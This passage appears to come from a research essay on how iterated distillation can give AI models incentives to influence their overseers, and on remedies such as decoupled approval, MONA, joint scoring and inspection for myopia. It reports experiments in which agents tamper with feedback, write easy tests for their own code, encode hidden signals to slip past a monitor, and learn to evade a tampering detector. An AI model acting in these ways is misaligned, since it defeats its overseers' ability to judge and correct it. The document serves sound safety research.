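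Their experiments fit this account. In one, half the pictures showed dogs, and the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80 percent of the labels. In another, 70 percent of the people in certain kinds of scene were female, but the first model already predicted 90 percent. With δ at 20 points, the formula gives no useful limit, and after 16 rounds the model predicted 97 percent. They also retrained GPT-2, an early language model, on a growing collection of text that began as entirely human-written. In each round, the model wrote 80 percent of the new text. The average number of quotation marks in its outputs rose from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable continuation, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled at random from the likely words.

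The same thing could happen in iterated distillation. For the half-listening overseer, an accurate model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. But if the software always outputs the likelier answer, the overseer hears "yes" every time and says "yes" 80 percent of the time. The next model learns 0.8, and the overseer still hears "yes" every time. The decoding setting alone has moved the overseer's verdicts by 20 percentage points, the same shift that a model optimising its influence would produce.

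Random sampling causes a slower kind of drift. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that a bell-shaped distribution collapses to a point if one repeatedly fits a new distribution to samples from the previous one. Each fitted standard deviation is slightly too small on average, and the errors compound. With ten samples per round, the expected standard deviation falls to about 6 percent of its original value after 100 rounds. With 1,000 samples, about 97.5 percent remains.

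Keeping some real data in the mix can prevent this. Bertrand and colleagues prove that retraining is stable near the best available model if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here λ is the amount of generated data per unit of real data, ε is the distance between the best available model and the real data, and L and α describe the smoothness and curvature of the training objective. Even when ε is zero, this guarantee holds only for at most one generated example for every two real ones. In experiments with image generators, training only on generated images always led to divergence. One generator remained stable with as many generated images as real ones when trained on small photographs of objects, but on faces it was stable only when λ was below about a half. In amplification, the answers that the overseer gives without the model's help take the place of the real data.

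Language models drift at very different rates. *Break Step* (2026) reports on eight models, each retrained for several generations on its own text. Five drifted slowly, and after three generations their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, was between a third higher and about twice as high as at the start. The other three became incoherent within three generations, and two of these began producing lists of words and switching between languages. A standard check for variety missed the failure in those two because the samples still all differed from one another.

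No one in these studies chose between models or rewarded an output for its effect on later data, so the results can show only that outputs influence later data. A falling loss would not be enough to show selection, since drift towards repetitive text also makes targets easier to match. A better test would run the same loop twice, once keeping lineages at random and once keeping those with the lowest loss on their own targets. Drift would affect both runs, so any extra movement towards easy targets in the second would come from selection. Krueger and colleagues made nearly this comparison by training learners with and without population-based training.

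### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Selection has little effect if each round of training erases the differences between lineages. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that some traits survive even when the training data seem unrelated to them, an effect they named *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and train a student on the rest, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

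Cloud and colleagues explained this by the initial weights that teacher and student share. For squared error, the argument is short. Let the student start at parameters θ and the teacher be at θ + d, where d is the change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that says how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, and one small gradient step towards them moves the student by ηJᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and d is

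dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

which cannot be negative, whatever the prompts are about. To first order, then, imitating the teacher on number sequences never moves the student away from the change that made the teacher love cats. The argument already treats the teacher as fixed, so a stop-gradient makes no difference to it.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activations. Pushing a teacher's activations along that direction while it wrote its data made its students name cats about 20 times as often as the original model did, and removing the direction from the training data prevented the transfer. However, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up a trait that is related to the teacher's but not the same.

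Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. In their tests, the effect was strongest when these matrices were of intermediate size and vanished when the researchers trained every weight. The effect also depended on context. In one setting, a student answered "wolf" 50.4 percent of the time when the evaluation used the same system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) as the training, and 12.9 percent without it, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model.

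Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer while training every weight in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They also tested the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that shared initial weights are necessary. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data differed, 19 percent of students did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Shared initial weights are therefore not strictly necessary, but they make a very large difference when students learn from number sequences. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its sampled numbers, those that came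 from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage.

Successive models in iterated distillation would normally share their weights, because each version continues from the last or starts from the same base. But a hidden signal would also have to pass through the overseer, who reads the model's help and writes something new. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. These findings suggest that a human writing in their own words would block most of it, though that may be too optimistic. Tang and colleagues found that random numbers drawn with the teacher's frequencies, in no meaningful order, kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia. They also point to two other groups who passed preferences between different model families through ordinary filtered text. An overseer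 that is a near copy of the model would probably block much less than a human.

### How long a trait lasts

Most of this work covers one step of training, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracks a preference for owls through ten steps. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to name owls, had each write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on each set of numbers alone. Each student then wrote the numbers used to train the next. The teachers mentioned owls in all of their replies to questions about animals. The first students did so in 55.6 percent of replies and the tenth students in 21.1 percent, while the original model never did in 300 replies.

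After the large initial drop, each generation kept 86 percent of its predecessor's rate at first and about 93 percent later. In the earlier selection example, where developers chose the best of ten copies before every round, removing a tenth of the deviation each time left the model at 0.91 instead of 0.6. Selection could therefore still have a large effect with retention this high, but the comparison overstates retention. Number sequences contain no examples that contradict a love of owls, whereas a vague answer to a cost question is scored against the overseer's detailed one. Vo and colleagues also picked two of the three teachers because most of those teachers' outputs passed the filter, so the rates may not be typical.

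Testing a lineage in only one setting can miss a trait that it still carries. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the direction of the teachers'. Adding one such student's shift to the original model, also without a system prompt, made it mention owls in about 19 percent of replies across the three lineages.

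In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, among them sycophancy, hopelessness and superstitious optimism, and trained a fresh copy of the original model each round on its predecessor's outputs. The traits mostly held steady or faded. They grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs on document-style text. In one chat experiment, 24 starting examples led to growth and 26 led to decay. When the researchers repeated runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random seeds after the first model, the growth recurred in none of ten runs for superstitious optimism and five of ten for sycophancy.

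All these chains restart from the same model every round, so each round affects the next only through the data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) uses the same design to separate damage to the data from drift in the parameters. Developers who build each version on the last would pass on the parameters too. For one model in *Break Step*, passing on the parameters made no difference to the drift, but it made a large difference when Roe and colleagues added a preference for the model's own outputs.

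### Choosing what the next model learns from

Image generators often offer a user four pictures, and the one the user picks may end up in a later training set. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out what happens when this goes on for many rounds. A curator sees K outputs and keeps output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the reward that the curator's preferences imply. The next model learns to imitate whatever the curator kept. If K is very large and the model can learn any distribution, the probability of each output changes by

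p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) e^r(x) / E[e^r]

where the average E is over the current model's outputs. After t rounds, the original probability of x has been multiplied by e^(t·r(x)) and rescaled. Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same solution when the penalty for leaving the original model has weight 1/t. Every extra round of picking favourites is like loosening that penalty.

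For any K above 1, the average of e^r provably rises every round as long as the outputs differ in reward. It converges to the highest level the first model could reach, and variation in reward disappears.

Suppose a model gives a vague reply 10 percent of the time and a detailed one otherwise. A curator picks one reply from each pair, and when the pair contains one of each kind, keeps the vague one two times out of three. The next model is then vague 13 percent of the time. The share of vague replies reaches 34 percent after five rounds and 73 percent after ten. If K, the number of replies the curator chooses from, were very large, the share would be 78 percent after five rounds and 99 percent after ten.

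No gradient passes through the curator at any point. Each round is ordinary imitation of stored text, and the curator's preferences enter only through which texts are there to imitate. The first gradient step of a round is nevertheless, on average,

E_{x ~ p_t} [ H(x) ∇ log p_t(x) ]

where H(x) is how much more common x is in the curated data than in the model's own outputs. In the example, H is 1.3 for vague replies in the first round and about 0.97 for detailed ones. This is a policy gradient with H as the reward. The selection has already done the weighting before training starts, so a stop-gradient has nothing to block.

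Whether training on curated outputs encourages a model to influence its overseer depends on how developers select the outputs. If they keep the most accurate cost estimates, they select for accuracy. But if they keep whole transcripts in which the model's verdict matched the overseer's, and train on all the model's outputs in them, the training data will overrepresent vague help that made the overseer's verdict easy to match. This filter would restore the incentive to influence targets, even though it looks like quality control.

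Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on images. In each of ten rounds they generated 50,000 small pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class at all, the mix of classes became steadily more uneven, because the classifier gives higher confidence to some classes than others. Adding real images kept the mix roughly even while the reward rose and then levelled off. These results are good evidence that selection can optimise a preference across rounds, but the preference was fixed, so the generator's outputs could not raise the reward by changing it.

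Human curators' preferences may shift along with the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) finds that this changes where retraining settles and can lead to both preference drift and a loss of diversity. In *The Alignment Game* (2025), a model's owner and the public curate in turn. Depending on how far their preferences differ, the model may collapse onto what both like, settle on a bland compromise, or refine the owner's choices.

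The closest experiment on language models is a second one by Roe and colleagues. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred reply always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, to imitate users who keep favouring the newest version. When each round continued from the previous model's weights, traits such as superstitious optimism grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, and the text usually stayed fairly coherent. The traits mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. Because the researchers built in the preference for the latest model's replies, the experiment shows that the effects of a steady preference compound when the weights carry over, but not that a model would try to create such a preference.

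### When the model is also the judge

If the curator is itself a version of the model, training may change the model's outputs and the curator's selection criteria at the same time. If the curator began to favor outputs typical of its own model family, it would reinforce any drift toward them.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, found that for most pairs of models and most criteria, judges favoured a related model's answers more than human raters and unrelated judges did. Roe and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues in which training language models on their own outputs made the text more fluent but increased the models' preference for their own writing.

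*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) comes closer to a full loop. It retrained a judge of text and images for four rounds on data that the judge had generated and filtered itself. The share of data that passed the filter rose from 19 to 43 percent, which could mean either that the judge was improving or that it was coming to agree with itself. Improvement is the more likely explanation, because the judge's scores on outside benchmarks also rose, by 10 percent on average in the first round and about 3 percent in each later one.

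*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) is the most direct test of whether writer and judge drift together. The study used two families of open language models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The models from each stage wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. The study measured how predictable a story was by the probability another language model assigned to each successive word.

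The models' stories became more predictable after training. Measured by a model from the other family, they were 7 to 9 percent less surprising than the untrained versions' stories for OLMo-2, and 24 to 25 percent less for Zephyr. When the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the data can't rule out a larger change, up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

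The trained judges developed other faults. Their choices depended more on the stories' length and the order in which they appeared, and asking which story was "more creative" no longer gave useful answers. One Zephyr judge chose a scrambled version of a story over the original 87 percent of the time.

This is evidence that a judge does not automatically drift along with its writer, at least in small models. But Nik Khah and Bahreini did not train a successor on the judges' choices, and even a slight preference would add up over repeated rounds of such training. If a tenth of a model's stories are of a predictable kind, and a judge comparing pairs of stories prefers that kind 51 percent of the time, their share after ten rounds is about 12 percent. If the judge prefers them 55 percent of the time, their share is about 23 percent.

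## Ways to remove the remaining incentives

The most direct way to keep selection between rounds from undoing a stop-gradient is to compare the candidates on targets that none of them influenced.

### Targets that no candidate influenced

The developers set aside some questions, and the overseer answers them without help from any candidate. The overseer can answer the easy ones alone and, for harder ones, consult the last model from before the candidates diverged.

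That older model still affects the targets. If it says "yes" to the half-listening overseer with probability 0.8, the targets are "yes" 70 percent of the time, and a candidate that says "yes" with probability 0.7 beats one at 0.6. But no candidate gains from its own influence on the targets, and once the winner becomes the next helper, the targets are "yes" only 65 percent of the time. Selection then pushes in the same direction as a round of retraining.

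The main drawbacks of shared targets are that they take up the overseer's time and become outdated. If the overseer always asks three subquestions, targets produced with a second-round helper reflect the work of 13 people. A fourth-round candidate, whose answers reflect the work of 40, loses marks wherever it improves on those targets. Shared targets also measure only how well a candidate imitates them, so a candidate no longer gains by giving vague help but doesn't lose by it either. To select against vague help, developers could have each candidate assist the overseer on questions with known answers and score the overseer's results.

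### Rotating learners among environments

Krueger and colleagues tested a related remedy, *context swapping*, in the experiments where population-based training (PBT) had restored the incentive. They trained N learners in N copies of the environment and moved every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its environment, for instance by cooperating in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit goes to the learner that enters that copy next. If N is larger than the number of steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before PBT ranks them.

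Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of learners trained without PBT. It also worked on the Q-learning program, which had no outer loop. The exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, where up to 20 percent of moves were still cooperative. Luck may explain this, because the previous occupant's move affects a learner's reward twice as much as its own move does, so a cooperator that follows a cooperator outranks a defector that follows a defector. With so few learners and a ranking based on one reward, this luck doesn't average out.

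In the simulated news service, swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far PBT changed the users. Without PBT, swapping mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable for this setting because the copies become different from one another, so what works for one audience may be wrong for the next.

In distillation, swapping would mean that each lineage learns from, and is scored on, targets written with another lineage's help. If lineages that give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 advise two half-listening overseers and then swap targets, their losses are 0.27 and 0.25. The lineage at 0.7 has the higher loss because it made its rival's targets easier. With only two lineages, swapping overcorrects slightly, so selection favours a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.6. The error shrinks as more lineages take part, because each one's help then benefits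 only one of many rivals. The news simulation suggests that the overseers must also remain interchangeable, which they would not be if one had worked with the same lineage for months and adapted to its style.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Another approach prevents an answer's effects on the world from influencing its score. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system that earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. The developers occasionally hide an answer, at random, and an automatic system scores it. Otherwise, people read the answer and the reward is zero. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes these as a reward mode and a read mode. The oracle never gains by using its answer to change events, because the answer cannot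 affect the world in reward mode and nothing can affect the reward in read mode.

Paul Christiano calls a similar scheme counterfactual oversight. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, people label a random subset of the questions, chosen after the model has answered them. If the model cannot predict which questions will be chosen, its answers to the labelled questions cannot differ noticeably from the answers that people use. People need to label only a small fraction of the questions. Christiano expects that less demanding precautions will usually be enough.

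Amplification could apply this to the model's help. When the overseer asks which transit design would cost less, the system withholds the model's reply 5 percent of the time. The overseer then works out the cost as a separate question, and the result becomes both the target for the withheld reply and the input to the verdict. In ordinary distillation, a model could imitate faithfully when scored and give vague replies when helping. Here any reply might be scored, so training penalizes vague ones.

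The remedy is only partial, because the overseer still needs the model's help to work out the loss. The system can hide one reply, but the frozen copy still answers the smaller questions beneath it. If the overseer worked alone, every target would reflect only what one person could do unaided, and the method would never get past its first round. Only the targets for the simplest questions can be fully independent of the model.

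A model with the goal of minimizing total loss could therefore still gain from a blank reply. In the earlier example, the reply added 2 units of loss on its own question and reduced the loss on later questions by 5 units. If the developers score 5 percent of all questions, the blank reply adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 units of loss on average. It removes 0.95 × 0.05 × 5, or about 0.24 units, because the overseer reads the reply 95 percent of the time and 5 percent of the later questions are scored. Random scoring makes both amounts smaller, but the reduction in loss is still larger than the increase.

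A reader of Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* noticed a similar leak. Suppose several groups train oracles to predict the stock market, and each group hides its own oracle's answers on different days. Each oracle then learns from days when the other oracles' forecasts were public and may have moved prices, so the oracles could learn manipulative predictions from one another. In distillation, the frozen copy is like another group's oracle. Even if the current model's answer is hidden, the overseer has already read the output of a nearly identical model.

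Dai also lists problems that the design does not address. For example, the trained model may still have goals beyond the current question.

### When the overseer gives ratings

Distillation by reward usually relies on policy gradients, so it needs different measures. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action the model takes from the action the overseer rates. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the model. The model carries out the first, the overseer rates the second, and the update uses only the rated one.

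Suppose flattering the overseer raises its next rating by 3 points, whatever is being rated, but a flattering answer deserves 1 point less than a plain one. Under ordinary training, the flattering answer scores 2 points higher than the plain one. With separate draws, the flattery the overseer has just read raises the ratings of both kinds of answer equally, so the flattering answer scores 1 point lower.

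The proof is short. Let k be the rated action, δ(k) its true approval and c the distortion caused by the action taken. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] E[∇ log π(k)]

where π(k) is the model's probability of k. The last factor is zero, because the gradient of a log-probability averages to zero, so the distortion drops out. Treutlein and Hudson point out that this gives the effect of a stop-gradient in cases where the score has no derivative.

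Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can change its own rating by pushing a block. The table shows how often agents tampered and how much reward they earned on the intended task.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
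| Approval, one action both taken and rated | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent with feedback it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The second and third rows use policy gradients. Most of the improvement came from training only on approval of the current step. Those agents still tampered when they happened to pass a block, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. A version based on Q-learning improved less, from 26 to 12 percent. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task, and training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than human raters could evaluate.

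The proof assumes that the distortion is the same whatever the overseer is rating. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because an action may raise its own rating specifically. A persuasive answer has this effect when the overseer reads it to rate it. The raters' job is also harder because they must judge actions the model did not take. Uesato and colleagues left open the case closest to iterated distillation, in which a model imitates a demonstrator it can influence.

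### Short-sighted training with far-sighted ratings

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), a short-sighted training method, stopped Gemini 1.5 Flash from writing easy tests for its own code. The overseer's approval reflects how useful it expects a step to be later. The model can therefore learn plans whose value the overseer recognises, but it gets no credit for setting up later rewards in ways the overseer didn't foresee.

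In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had the model rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote more negative summaries for some nationalities and used the tone to decide. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't catch this. Under MONA, changing the stated nationality made little difference to the decisions, and the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

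They then changed the source of the approval by having a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary and using its result to rate the summary. The problem came back, because the model learned to pass nationality to the frozen decision-maker through the tone of the text. Freezing the decision-maker had removed the incentive to coordinate with a future self, but not with the frozen model. Developers of iterated distillation could make the same mistake by rating help by how well a frozen copy then predicted the overseer's verdict.

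Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on actual results. One of the safest ways is for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be without seeing its results. At the other extreme, the overseer rates the action by its final outcome, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The third experiment is a small grid world in which an agent should push one block into a hole, but can block a camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the released data that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval from a trained classifier. The best such agent never cheated either, but it did the task only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps,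 compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that seldom achieves anything has few chances to cheat, so the result leaves open whether imperfect approval is safe.

A model trained with MONA cannot learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts until the game was over. In 2025 they advised against training current systems with MONA. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected test outputs, so developers have to keep each step small enough to evaluate.

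### Many small predictors

A model with little influence has less reason to exploit it. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a market in which many predictors each report a probability, the world responds to their weighted average, and each predictor earns a score for its own report. In equilibrium, as a predictor's weight falls, its error falls in proportion.

The half-listening overseer shows how quickly this works. Suppose the overseer hears the average of n equally weighted predictors, and each minimises its own squared error, taking its influence into account and the other reports as given. They settle at

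p = (0.6n − 0.5)/(n − 1)

A single predictor would give "yes" a probability of 1. Two predictors settle at 0.7, ten at about 0.61, and a hundred at about 0.601, close to the accurate 0.6.

One heavily weighted predictor can still distort the average. The predictors with little weight will then forecast the distorted outcome accurately, so their reports are better than the average the overseer receives. The predictors also have to be separate. A hundred copies of one model may behave like a single heavily weighted predictor, either because the developers train their shared weights on the copies' total score or because each copy predicts that the others will give the same report it does. The calculation also doesn't cover a predictor that steers the overseer towards wording that only it predicts.

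### Predictors that compete

Scoring predictors against each other can remove the incentive to make outcomes easier to predict, even with only two predictors. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) gives each predictor its own score minus the average score of its rivals on the same outcome. If one predictor makes the outcome easier to predict, all the raw scores rise and the differences between them stay the same.

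For the half-listening overseer, let p and r be two reported probabilities, and suppose the overseer hears their average. The first predictor's squared-error loss minus the second's works out to

(p − r)(0.5(p + r) − 0.6)

Its derivative with respect to p is p − 0.6, so the first predictor does best by reporting 0.6, whatever its rival reports. If the predictors were scored separately, they would settle at 0.7.

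Hudson developed the rule for a harder problem, in which a decision-maker asks what would happen under each option and then takes the most attractive one. Suppose the first transit design has a 50 percent chance of opening on time and the second has a 25 percent chance. If a lone predictor answers honestly, the city picks the first design, whose outcome is harder to predict, and the predictor's expected log score is −0.69. If it says that the first design has only a 20 percent chance, the city picks the second and the expected score improves to −0.56. This lie stops working when there are two predictors and each gets the relative score. If both tell it, each scores zero, and either can gain 0.22 in expectation by telling the truth about the first design, provided the city goes by the more favourable report on each option.

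Hudson proves that honest reports are an equilibrium and that the decision-maker gets the best option in every equilibrium. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the property by accident. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, takes a different approach to yes-or-no questions, constructing rules that discourage manipulation in a model that includes audits.

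In Hudson's experiments, small networks predicted eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. The training gradient deliberately included their influence on the choice of action. Networks trained without competition became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving.

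One version scored each network against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. Its gradients were nearly the same as those from training without the influence term, because that term weights each outcome by its loss, and the loss here is a difference that equals zero. A second version randomly changed the network to produce two slightly different predictions that competed. This undid existing manipulation faster and more completely than removing the influence term did.

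A relative score could thus serve the same purpose as a stop-gradient, even after a switch to policy gradients. It might also help when a predictor itself searches for the best-scoring prediction, or when developers select among predictors, as long as the search or selection uses the relative score.

The proofs assume that all predictors have access to the true probabilities. In distillation, one predictor might get the overseer to adopt a phrase to which the other assigned a low probability. It would then benefit from both its own lower loss and the other's higher loss. The extra compute needed to run a second predictor is a smaller concern. Nobody has yet shown that the method works when the outcome is a page of text.

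### Inspecting the model before the overseer consults it

None of these measures shows what a trained model is trying to do. Hubinger proposes that the overseer inspect the model every time the consulted copy changes, both with tools that examine its internal workings and with inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. The previous copy helps the overseer do this, so the overseer is at least as capable as any target the model has learned from.

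Hubinger worries most about a model that deceives its overseer, because such a model may learn to hide the evidence. Checks must be frequent enough to catch deception when it first appears. Because that may be too hard, Hubinger suggests checking for myopia instead. A myopic model has no reason to deceive its overseer or weaken later inspections, and myopia may be easier to confirm than the absence of every kind of deception.

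It is much less certain that anyone can carry out such a check, and Hubinger raises three doubts himself. The model may become more capable than its targets, for instance by finding a more compact way to do the same work. Hiding something may be easier than finding it, even for a stronger overseer. Ordinary training may also produce models too opaque to ever pass the check.

Another difficulty is that a model may represent the overseer's eventual verdict simply because it is a good predictor. Detecting that representation would not show that the model selects outputs to change the verdict, so the tools would have to trace how the model uses the information.

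Developers also have to decide what to do with a failed check. Hubinger describes a variant that adds the overseer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe to the training loss. Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting experiment gives a reason for caution. They trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. When they penalised a new agent for setting off the detector, that agent learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84 percent of episodes and did so undetected in 46 percent.

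Discarding models that fail is safer, but it is still a form of selection. Suppose one trained model in ten is myopic, and the check passes all of those and a tenth of the others. Developers who retrain until a model passes would then end up with a non-myopic model about 47 percent of the time.

The measures act on different channels. In this comparison, "partly" means that a measure weakens the incentive, or removes it only under the conditions described above.

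| Measure | Current update | Model's own goals | Selection between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, uninfluenced targets | no | no | yes |
| Context swapping | partly | no | partly |
| Randomly withheld answers | partly | partly | partly |
| Decoupled approval | partly | no | no |
| MONA | yes, across steps | no | no |
| Many small predictors | partly | partly | partly |
| Joint scoring | yes, in toy tests | partly | partly |
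| Inspection for myopia | no | yes, if the check works | partly |
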